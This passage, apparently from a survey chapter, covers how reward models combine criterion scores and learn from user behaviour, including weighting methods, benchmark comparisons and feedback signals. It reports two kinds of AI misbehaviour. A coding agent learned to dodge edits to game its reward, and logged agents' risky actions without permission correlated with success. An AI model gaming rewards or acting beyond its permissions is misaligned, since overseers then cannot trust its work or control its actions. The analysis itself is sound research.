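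Separate criterion scores may not measure separate things. The same paper examined a 340-billion-parameter model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished good responses from bad ones on safety questions. In maths and code, the scores of the two groups overlapped heavily, and changing the weights cannot recover a distinction that the scores miss.

Training on criteria and preferences together improved the criterion scores. Using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and about 20,000 rated responses, Zhang and colleagues trained a criterion head alone and then together with a preference head on 40,000 preference samples. The average of the criterion scores rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, where guessing gives 50. The average counts every criterion equally, so these gains did not come from tuning the weights.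 The gain on RM-Bench was 12.4 points with this model but only 2.3 points with a smaller one.

The preference head's RewardBench average also rose, from 64.2 to 71.0, with a 2-billion-parameter model and the same amount of data. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against the different reward models and scored the results with a separate model that stood in for human judgement. This score kept rising for policies trained against the jointly trained model, but for those trained against the ordinary preference model it rose slowly and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

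They support the method with a theorem that, for every response,

average criterion score ≥ c × preference score − ε

so that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average across the criteria. The theorem assumes that the criterion ratings, taken together, correlate positively with the preferences. This is reasonable for carefully collected data but less so for clicks from users who reward agreement over accuracy. The guarantee may also be weak. Both scores are linear functions of bounded features, so the inequality always holds for some large enough ε, and it is informative only if ε is small. Even then it covers just the average, and a response could meet it while doing very badly on safety.

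Zhang and colleagues also added a gating network like ArmoRM's. Their 8-billion-parameter version equalled ArmoRM's RewardBench average of 90.4 with 20,000 rated responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,400, and with 80,000 preference samples for the gating network instead of about a million. (ArmoRM's original score of 89.0 included a group of older test sets that this average leaves out.)

### Where these models stand in 2026

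*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that ArmoRM topped the RewardBench leaderboard at its release. By September 2025 it had dropped to 24th, according to the ranking in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). Later models that also predict several criterion scores ranked higher, with two versions of QRM in 3rd and 12th place and URM in 13th.

ArmoRM is much further behind on newer tests. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared their reward model with earlier ones on three benchmarks.

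| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 69.3 | 59.7 | 73.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 79.7 |
| CAMEL, always reflecting | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

ArmoRM has the lowest average among the eight compared models that output a score directly. CAMEL has no numerical weights. It gives a quick verdict on two responses, writes a short reflection, and then gives a final verdict. Its instructions are to eliminate any response that is unsafe, inaccurate or off-topic, in that order, and only then to compare how complete and helpful the responses are. This means a friendly tone cannot make up for a false statement, as it could in a weighted sum.

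Better preference data seems to have made an even larger difference. In RM-Bench results reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), ArmoRM scores 69.2 and the best model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 96.0. The two are about the same size, but the Skywork model was trained on 40 million preference pairs. On the hardest comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, ArmoRM scores 55.8 and the Skywork model 93.5. ArmoRM's 55.8 was good for its generation, since two earlier Skywork models scored only 49.3 and 42.1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) stresses data quality and reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter version beats a 70-billion-parameter model on most of its benchmarks.

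A high benchmark score does not guarantee good training results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test in which the reward model chooses among four responses, and scores fell by about 20 points. The best Skywork model scored 84.1, QRM 76.7 and URM 73.9. When Malik and colleagues used reward models to train policies, the results could be much worse if the reward model and the policy came from different model families, so the top-ranked reward model was not always the best choice.

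Researchers still use ArmoRM's individual criterion scores. For example, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the helpfulness and honesty scores as two separate measures of preference and leaves out the gating network.

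## Do learned weights beat equal or expert-set weights?

Fitting weights requires labels, and the simplest alternative is to weight every criterion equally. Psychologists compared the two approaches decades before chat assistants existed, and equal weights often performed better.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate psychology students some years after admitting them. The predictors were a standardised test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Predictions using regression weights fitted to half of the 111 students correlated 0.38 with the ratings of students not used in the fit, while equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48.

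The table gives the same comparison for three of his examples. The random weights had the right signs but arbitrary sizes.

| Outcome | Data | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 861 patients, 11 scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 90 students, 10 measures | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
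| Later faculty ratings | 111 students, 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 78 people per score. Regression weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases.

Another reason is that moderate changes in the weights often make little difference to the result. Dawes points out that if X and Y are uncorrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80, even though the first formula gives Y four times the relative weight that the second does. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the two totals rises to 0.93. If they correlate at −0.5, it falls to 0.50, and for normally distributed scores the two formulas disagree a third of the time about which of two cases is better. Weights therefore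 matter most when criteria conflict, as correctness and friendliness did in the rice example.

Equal weighting also requires some knowledge. Someone must choose relevant predictors, know whether each one is positively or negatively related to the outcome, and put them on a common scale before adding them. Dawes thought people are good at choosing predictors but bad at combining them.

Noise in the outcome favours equal weights too. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, fitted weights to each sample and tested them on the full dataset. They advise against regression weights unless the error is tiny by the standards of social science or there are more than 100 observations per predictor. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science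 Prediction"* (2018) explains the result as a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but noise doesn't change them from sample to sample as it does fitted weights.

This advice is disputed. *Simpler Isn't Better* partly repeats the simulations with parameters restricted to values plausible in social science, and recommends regression except in the rare case where researchers already know a lot about how the parameters relate. For reward models, the dispute matters less than the number of criteria. With three criteria, a thousand thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks give about 333 labels per criterion, which is enough by either of Dawes's thresholds, but with a 329-item rubric they give only about three per criterion.

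### What a weight is worth in practice

Dawes put his predictors on a common scale before adding them. Developers who use a language model as judge often add its raw scores, and then equal weights don't give criteria equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measure the difference. Their judge answers yes or no to whether a response satisfies a criterion, and the score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so a confident judge gives large positive or negative numbers. They write each score as

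D = a + Δ·Y + ε

Y is 1 if the response really satisfies the criterion and 0 if it does not. The average score of responses that fail is a, and Δ, the "reward gain", is how much higher the average is for responses that pass. The residual ε is whatever remains, and it averages zero among both the passes and the failures. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding them up gives

R = constant + Σ wₖΔₖYₖ + Σ wₖεₖ

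Satisfying criterion k therefore raises the composite score by wₖΔₖ on average, and this product is its effective weight.

Suppose a judge checks answers to the rice question on two criteria. It scores "gives the right number of days" with low confidence, averaging 1 for answers that pass and −1 for those that fail, a gain of 2. It scores "has a friendly tone" with high confidence, averaging 6 for answers that pass and −2 for those that fail, a gain of 8. A developer who cares more about accuracy gives it a weight of 0.6 and gives tone 0.4.

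| | Days | Tone | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, brusque answer | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vague, friendly answer | −1 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The effective weights are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for accuracy and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for tone, so the friendly answer wins by 2.0. Dividing each weight by its gain gives 0.3 for accuracy and 0.05 for tone, which makes the effective weights 0.6 and 0.4. The accurate answer then leads by 0.2, as the developer intended.

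Real gains vary a lot. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge on the PointRubric benchmark, Fan and colleagues found an average gain of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9 (a variance of 86). A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one that is one standard deviation below.

### Why equalising the gains made rankings worse

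Fan and colleagues used the true labels, which developers would rarely have, to rescale every criterion so that all the gains were equal. This made the rankings worse. Their main measure is the share of prompts for which the reward ranks all the responses correctly, with those that satisfy more criteria placed higher. On PointRubric the share fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B as judge and from 84.9% to 79.1% with the larger Qwen3.6-27B. On RubricHub-6, a harder set with 16 criteria and six responses per prompt, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0% with the larger judge.

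The rice example shows why. Suppose the judge scores the accurate answer 1.5 points too low for the number of days. With the adjusted weights, this error lowers the answer's total by 0.45, more than twice its lead. The same error on tone would lower the total by 0.075. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the residual along with the signal, and a small gain often means the judge separates passes from failures poorly. Equalising therefore gives more weight to the judge's least reliable scores.

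For any two responses i and j, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward exactly:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it always favours the response that satisfies more criteria. G comes from the unequal gains. It favours the better response if the criteria that only that response satisfies have high gains, and the worse response if they have low gains. E is the difference in residuals. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores ordered 99% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86% when it was negative. Equalising removes G but increases E.

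Fan and colleagues instead propose clipping the scores with a method that needs no labels. For each prompt, the method pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It uses the median of each cluster as a limit and moves any score outside the limits to the nearer limit.

Suppose scores are clipped to between −4 and 5. One response scores 5, 4 and −4 on three criteria, so it satisfies two of them, and another scores −4, −4 and 20, so it satisfies one. Without clipping, the totals are 5 and 12, and the worse response ranks first because of the judge's extreme confidence on one criterion. Clipping reduces the 20 to 5 and the second total to −3, so the better response ranks first.

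With equal weights, clipping raised the share of fully correct rankings by 0.5 to 5.1 points over raw scores across all four combinations of judge and dataset. Nearly all of this gain came from the upper limit. Of 1,964 groups of responses, clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 correctly, and clipping only at the top ranked 1,004 correctly.

The benefit was larger in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks, with three runs for each kind of reward, and tested it on WritingBench, where scores run from 10 to 100. Before this training, the model scored 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, and training on clipped scores raised it to 52.2.

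### Equal, official and learned weights compared

The same paper compares three sets of weights. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. The learned weights come from a network with 609 parameters, which takes as input the judge's scores for all the responses to a prompt and the type of each criterion, and gives each criterion a positive weight. Fan and colleagues trained it with the hinge loss that OpenAI used for Rule-Based Rewards. They tested each set of weights with two judges and five ways of transforming the scores, one of which keeps only each response's wins and losses against the others in its group. The figures are percentages of prompts with a fully correct ranking.

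| Score used | Mistral-7B: equal | Official | Learned | Qwen3.6-27B: equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |
| Yes or no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Probability of "yes" | 74.47 | 74.47 | 75.05 | 81.38 | 80.42 | 81.96 |
| Wins within the group | 70.63 | 70.25 | 72.17 | 78.69 | 79.08 | 79.08 |
| Clipped | 80.23 | 79.85 | 81.65 | 81.00 | 81.38 | 82.92 |

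Learned weights beat equal weights in nine of the ten settings, by 0.38 to 5.19 points, and scored 0.19 points lower in the tenth. Official weights scored lower than equal weights in four settings and matched them in two.

The official weights' poor performance is surprising, because Fan and colleagues used those same weights to compute the correct ranking. No other weights could have done better with a perfect judge. But with a real judge, a weight of 3 on a criterion with a small gain can count for less than a weight of 1 on a criterion with a large gain. Experts can therefore be right about what matters and still choose weights that work badly with a particular judge.

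Most of the gains from learning the weights are small. Judging from the percentages, the test set has about 520 prompts, so learned weights lose by one prompt in the only setting where they do worse, and their smallest win is by two. The two largest gains are with yes-or-no scores, probably because equal weights leave many responses tied and unequal weights separate them. The average gain over the other eight settings is 0.8 points. With raw scores and equal weights, replacing Mistral-7B with the larger judge adds 5.8 points. Clipping adds 4.4 points for Mistral-7B but subtracts 0.6 for the larger judge.

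The weights were also learned from unusually good data. Every response had labels for whether it actually satisfied each criterion, and these labels are much cleaner than click records. Even so, Fan and colleagues warn that the weights are prone to overfitting, and they used cross-validation to choose how long to train the network and how strongly to regularize it.

### Weights that need no outcome labels

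Developers who lack such labels can ask a language model which criteria matter. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with equal weights using a question about the capital of France. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain "Paris", because the two minor criteria together count for more than correctness.

When GPT-4.1 assigned numerical weights directly, accuracy rose by less than one point over equal weights on four of six benchmarks of paired responses and fell on the other two. Yang and colleagues got better results by instead asking GPT-4.1 which of two criteria was more important, for every pair and in both orders. They then computed the weights whose ratios best fit the answers. For example, if correctness beats both clarity and friendliness, clarity and friendliness tie, and a win counts as a 3-to-1 ratio, the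 weights are 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of the others.

These weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favor because Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each benchmark, although they report that it still beats the strongest alternative on average over a range of ratios. The weights also gave better results in training, where Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 42.1% to 46.4%, compared with 43.7% for equal weights.

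The strongest competing method gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts are correlated, so that three versions of the same requirement do not count three times. It beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points without using any measure of how important each criterion is.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, combine this idea with a measure of how far the criterion scores spread. During training, a judge compares every pair of the policy's eight responses on each criterion, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. The weight taken from the data is proportional to

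spread of the win rates × Σ(1 − correlation with each other criterion)

A criterion thus gets more weight if it separates the responses and doesn't duplicate the other criteria. The method then blends these weights with preset ones that a language model assigned when it wrote the rubric. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a poem about lasting love, and the weights are as follows.

| Criterion | Spread | Non-overlap | Weight from data | Preset weight | Blend |
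|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an original poem | 0.387 | 0.669 | 0.241 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| Expresses the requested contrast | 0.344 | 0.922 | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.299 |
| Uses poetic craft | 0.364 | 0.778 | 0.264 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Keeps a sincere romantic tone | 0.388 | 0.552 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The requested contrast has the smallest spread, but it gets the largest weight from the data because it overlaps least with the other criteria. In this case, blending leaves every weight within about 0.01 of its preset value.

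Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the blended weights and got an average of 63.02 on four benchmarks, against 60.24 with the preset weights alone. Much of the method's performance comes from rewarding a response for being close to the best win rates in its group and far from the worst, instead of adding up the weighted scores. Replacing that step with an ordinary weighted average, while keeping the blended weights, lowered the result to 59.83. The method also needs 112 judging calls per prompt, compared with 8 for methods that score each response once. Since the same model judged both the training and the benchmarks, some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

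Weights based on spread and correlation can't show whether users care about a criterion. They can also favor noisy criteria, because a criterion that the judge scores almost at random will vary a lot and correlate with nothing. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) treats correlation in nearly the opposite way. It uses a model from educational testing, in which a question is informative if strong students pass it and weak ones fail, to measure how much each criterion's verdict reveals about a quality that all the criteria share. This protects against random scores, but it would tend to discount a criterion such as safety if safety had little to do with the rest. The method keeps this measure separate from the points that specify how much a criterion should count.

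### Letting the judge do the weighing

Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results in both medicine and science when the judge rated each response as a whole. They found that fixed weighted sums give more control but "can be brittle" and hard to tune. OpenAI also dropped explicit weights in its work on learning rubrics from user behaviour.

The comparison does not show that the judge weighted the criteria better. The weighted sum treated each criterion as either met or unmet, whereas a judge giving an overall rating could allow partial credit or account for something the rubric left out. The judge's implicit weights may also vary from one response to the next.

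Another of their tests suggests that importance labels add little. A policy trained without labels such as "essential" and "important" scored 38.8% on 1,000 medical prompts, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them, a difference Gunjal and colleagues regard as minimal. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Replacing the rubrics written for each question with four generic criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, also hurt performance. As in Dawes's examples, the choice of criteria seems to matter more than the weights.

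### When fitting is worth the cost

Fitting weights is most promising when the same few criteria apply to every prompt and there are hundreds of trustworthy labels for each criterion. When a rubric is written for a single question, developers can't fit a weight for each criterion in the usual way, because the criteria may never appear again. They can then fit weights only for types of criteria, as Fan and colleagues did with hard and soft ones, or use a model to estimate how important each criterion is.

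The case for learning weights is stronger when the criteria conflict. If accurate answers are usually blunt, for example, equal weights set a trade-off between accuracy and warmth that is unlikely to be the right one. If answers that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the others, almost any positive weights will rank the answers similarly.

Labels are the main expense, so it makes sense to use some of them for a test first. Developers can standardise the scores, add them with equal weights, and measure how well the total predicts held-out outcomes. If fitted weights don't clearly predict those outcomes better, the money would probably be better spent on improving the judge or the criteria.

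## What can be learned from what users do?

Users of a working product produce outcome signals at no extra cost, and in far larger numbers than a developer could buy from annotators. The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which suggests the programmer's next edit. Tab's model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Cursor releases new versions of the model throughout the day and trains on which suggestions people accept or reject.

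To use behaviour as a training target, developers must decide which event counts, which response it belongs to, and what to assume when nothing happens. This is fairly easy for Tab, because programmers respond to a suggestion almost at once. Cursor had more trouble with Composer, its coding agent, whose reward depends partly on the edits it makes. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Without a fix, it would have made far fewer edits. The company caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

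Some signals need no deliberate action from the user. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of 59 paid workers as they read a chatbot's answers. A reward model predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy with these data and 55% from the text alone. But a long look can mean interest or confusion, and few people would leave a webcam on for this purpose.

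### The user's next message

In a chat, a user's next message can reveal what they thought of the last answer. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. They first had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no view of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

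For the full dataset, the same model sorted messages into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. Peng and colleagues then relabelled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a closely related answer within two turns. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They dropped the remaining neutral cases, which left about 186,000 responses labelled from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction).

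These labels have an order but no known spacing. Nobody can say whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Ordinal regression handles this by asking three yes-or-no questions about each response: is its label above 1, above 2, above 3? Suppose the model gives these probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the true label is 3. The right answers are yes, yes and no, so the loss is

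−ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln(1 − 0.1) = 0.72

and most of it comes from the second question. The reward is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6, the label the model expects on average. (This last step does treat the levels as evenly spaced.)

WildReward's scores, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, are meant to be comparable across prompts. On 948 held-out responses, WildReward was better than reward models trained on pairs at distinguishing the responses users liked from those they disliked. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7 on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, compared with 55.8 for ArmoRM and 62.8 for the best of the other conventional reward models. This was the highest score on those comparisons in the paper, but the paper did not test the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. On RewardBench, WildReward scored 86.0, below ArmoRM's 90.4. WildReward starts from a newer language model than ArmoRM, so user feedback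 may not explain all of its gains.

WildReward was also useful for training. Peng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write eight responses to each prompt, then trained it to favour the response the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Llama's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. The researchers also found that a dataset of the same size produced a better reward model when it came from ten times as many users.

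The 572 corrected refusals had a large effect. On RM-Bench prompts that a model should refuse, the 4-billion-parameter version preferred the refusal 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. On harmless prompts, where the helpful answer should win, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Refusals are probably so rare in the data that a few hundred labels determine how the model treats them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that fewer than 1% of WildChat responses were refusals. At that rate, 186,000 responses would include fewer than 1,860 refusals.

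WildReward may have learned partly from another model's judgements rather than users' opinions. When a user's message was unclear, the labelling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to judge the answer itself and label it positive if it was good or a rejection if it was poor. Only about one in 18 clear reactions in the first sample was positive, but positive labels make up roughly 30% of the final dataset. Relabelled neutral cases account for less than a quarter of those positives, so some of the rest may come from gpt-oss-120b's own judgements.

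### Liking an answer and reacting to it

Many products record only positive actions, such as copying or sharing an answer, and a user who does neither may still have been satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, separate the two questions with the formula

observed reaction = liked × inclined to react

where each term is 0 or 1. The log shows a copy only if both are 1. People often copy a factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

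Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 factual answers and 1,000 conversational ones, and users like 60% of each. They are inclined to copy half of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the conversational ones they like. Suppose also that whether users are inclined to react to an answer does not depend on whether they like it.

| | Factual | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 300 | 30 |
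| Liked, not inclined to copy | 300 | 570 |
| Disliked, inclined to copy a good answer | 200 | 20 |
| Disliked, not inclined to copy | 200 | 380 |
| Share copied | 30% | 3% |
| Chance that an uncopied answer was liked | 43% | 59% |

If users like factual and conversational answers equally but copy the factual ones ten times as often, a reward model that counts every uncopied answer as a failure will rate factual answers ten times as good. If the conversational answers are also friendlier, weights fitted to raw copies will penalise friendliness.

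The correction gives each uncopied answer a fractional label. If p is the chance that the user liked the answer and t the chance of being inclined to react, then

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The probability that an uncopied factual answer was liked is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.43, so each one counts as 0.43 of a liked answer and 0.57 of a disliked one. The 700 uncopied factual answers add 300 likes to the 300 from copied answers, for a total of 600. The 970 uncopied conversational answers add 570 likes to the 30 from copied answers, which also makes 600.

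Developers know neither p nor t, so Wang, Yang and colleagues train two small networks, one for each, to estimate them from the prompt and response. In every round, they compute the fractional labels from the current estimates, then use those labels to update the networks. They prove that the resulting training objective is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct.

That condition is hard to meet, because the copy rate determines only the product of p and t. A rate of 30% fits both p = 0.6 with t = 0.5 and p = 0.5 with t = 0.6, but the corrected number of liked answers is 600 with the first pair and 500 with the second. The networks can estimate p and t separately only under assumptions about how liking and reacting vary with the text. Asking a random sample of users whether they liked the answer would provide better evidence.

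Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on reactions they simulated from the known ratings in three datasets. A reward model that counted silence as dislike explained 15% of the variance in the ratings on UltraFeedback, 12% on HelpSteer and 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF. With the new method, the reward model explained 52%, 31% and 79%, while the best competing methods reached 48%, 28% and 75%. But the chance of a simulated reaction depended only on whether the response was good, so the tests leave out differences like the one between factual and conversational answers, which motivated the method. The method also assumes that every reaction signals approval, whereas people sometimes copy an answer to complain about it.

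### Merged code and surviving code

For coding assistants, what happens to the code is a more informative signal than a click. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 38,241 logged conversations with OpenHands, a coding agent, into 151,837 segments. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent marks the work as finished.

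The study compared two outcomes. The first is whether the team merged the pull request (the proposed change) that a segment contributed to. The second is code survival, the share of the lines written in that segment that remain in the final merged change. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines, the user asks for a different approach, and the agent writes 80 new lines and keeps 5 of the old ones. If the team merges the result, both segments count as successes under the first measure, but their survival scores are 0.05 and 1. Only 6% of segments had a merge label, and only 4% had a survival label.

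To make use of the rest, Wang, Chen and colleagues had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, label every segment on 24 criteria without seeing the outcomes. Thirteen criteria cover the agent's faults, such as too little testing, and two cover technical failures outside the task. The other nine describe any reply from the user, including whether the user asked to undo the work. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic, to predict these labels for every segment and the outcome where it was known.

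The table gives each critic's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. "Best of 8" is the success rate when the critic picks one of eight attempts at each benchmark task. It covers only the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. Picking at random on these tasks gives 57.9%.

| Critic trained on | AUC, merge | AUC, survival | Best of 8, merge | Best of 8, survival |
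|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks only | 0.48 | 0.45 | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Real outcomes added | 0.64 | 0.65 | 57.1% | 63.6% |
| Real outcomes and criteria added | 0.58 | 0.69 | 72.1% | 73.8% |

A critic trained only on whether code passed tests could not predict what happened to code in real use. Wang, Chen and colleagues also conclude that survival is the better target, citing the scores of 0.69 and 0.58 in the last row. But these scores are not directly comparable, because each critic was scored on its own target, and without the criteria the two critics score almost the same. How survival was coded mattered more. The critic reached 0.69 when only complete survival counted as success, 0.54 when half the lines were enough, and 0.51 when it predicted the share of surviving lines directly. On the benchmark tasks, where both critics can be compared on the same measure, the one trained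 on survival leads by 6.5 points without the criteria and by 1.7 with them.

Several criteria that strongly predicted failure on tests had little connection with real outcomes. The next table shows how much the success rate changed, in percentage points, when a criterion was present.

| Criterion | Real outcomes | Two test benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21 and −21 |
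| Too little testing | −1 | −21 and −14 |
| Too little debugging | +2 | −18 and −15 |
| Misunderstood the request | −5 | −25 and −16 |
| Repeated a failed action | +6 | −20 and −19 |
| Risky action without permission | +5 | too few cases |
| User asked to undo work | −13 | no user present |
| User showed frustration | +1 | no user present |

Noise in the outcomes probably explains part of the contrast. Another reason is that a user who receives half-finished code can ask for the rest, while a benchmark ends after the first attempt. Requests to undo the work predicted failure, but frustration did not.

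Risky actions were associated with better outcomes, and the difference is statistically significant, so weights fitted to these data might reward an agent for acting without permission. This may be because risky actions include pushing code straight to a project's main branch, which can put the code in place whether or not anyone approves it. The figures compare one criterion at a time, and a regression that accounted for task size might give a different sign.

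Selecting training data by real outcomes also worked better than selecting it by the critic's predictions of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived completely, and the share of 500 benchmark tasks it solved rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Fine-tuning on the same number of segments chosen with the critic gave 47.8%, and fine-tuning on a random selection gave 46.2%.

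### What reward models learn from users and from experts

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGO, an OpenAI method for recovering a readable rubric from a trained reward model. A language model writes candidate rubrics, and a judge uses each one to compare pairs of responses. A rubric scores higher when the judge's preference probabilities are closer to the reward model's, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write rubrics that score well.

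ARGO was applied to two reward models. The first had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. In its rubric, relevance ranked first, "concrete deliverables" such as code and lists ranked second, and accuracy ranked fourth. The deliverables were described as valuable even with minor inaccuracies. The rubric also included a preference for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. The second model had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. Its rubric favored exact answers with few extras, and accuracy without invented details or claims to have done things the assistant could not do, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so differences in taste may not fully explain why the rubrics differ.

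For ordinary users, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate, while rubrics trained on the users' raw choices were about 64% accurate. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in users' choices, which gives the rubric writer a steadier target. If 70 out of 100 users would prefer answer A to answer B, a single user picks B 30% of the time, but a reward model trained on many similar choices can learn that A has about a 70% chance of being preferred.

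The importance of the 12-point gain depends on which labels were used to measure accuracy. In their main results, Sodhi and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the reward model on held-out pairs, and they give no other definition for this comparison. If the same definition applies, the better rubrics were trained on the same kind of label they were tested on, so the gain does not show that they predict users better. In the example, a rubric that always chose A would agree with the reward model every time but with individual users only 70% of the time. Smoothing also does not remove biases that most users share, such as a taste for flattery.

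The expert rubrics lost most of their explicit weights as agreement improved. In the first 200 training steps, the rubrics relied on caps, such as a maximum overall score of 3 for an answer that made up a citation. From step 200 to 599 they used percentages, with 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. After step 600 most of the caps and weights were gone, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria. Sodhi and colleagues say that the early rules were easy to misapply. But the wording of the criteria changed over the same period, and no test isolated the effect of removing the weights. Readers can learn from the final rubrics which qualities the reward model rewards, but less about how it trades one against another.

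### Are users better judges than trained annotators?

Users have one clear advantage over annotators because they know what they wanted, while an annotator has to guess from the request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked models to revise answers that real users had complained about. A large model fixed 89% of the problems when shown the complaint and 70% without it. A small model fixed 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

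The grader in this experiment was another model, which checked whether the revision addressed the complaint. On real conversations, its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (a kappa of 0.24). The evidence is firmer for errors that the researchers planted, where kappa was 0.81. On those errors, feedback that explained the fix raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small model's from 42.7% to 77.9%. In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation.

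Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that automated judges often missed the improvement. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a strong judge preferred that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Human annotators struggled too, because the responses were long and required expertise in many subjects. But only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than pointing out a fault.

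Liu, Zhang and Choi are more sceptical. They found that prompts whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should refuse. They also trained Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, to favour responses that users had praised over ones they had criticised. When the training data came from LMSYS, a collection of chats with many models, the model's score on the simple MT-Bench questions stayed at 6.09, and its score on the harder WildBench fell from 26.0 to 21.3.

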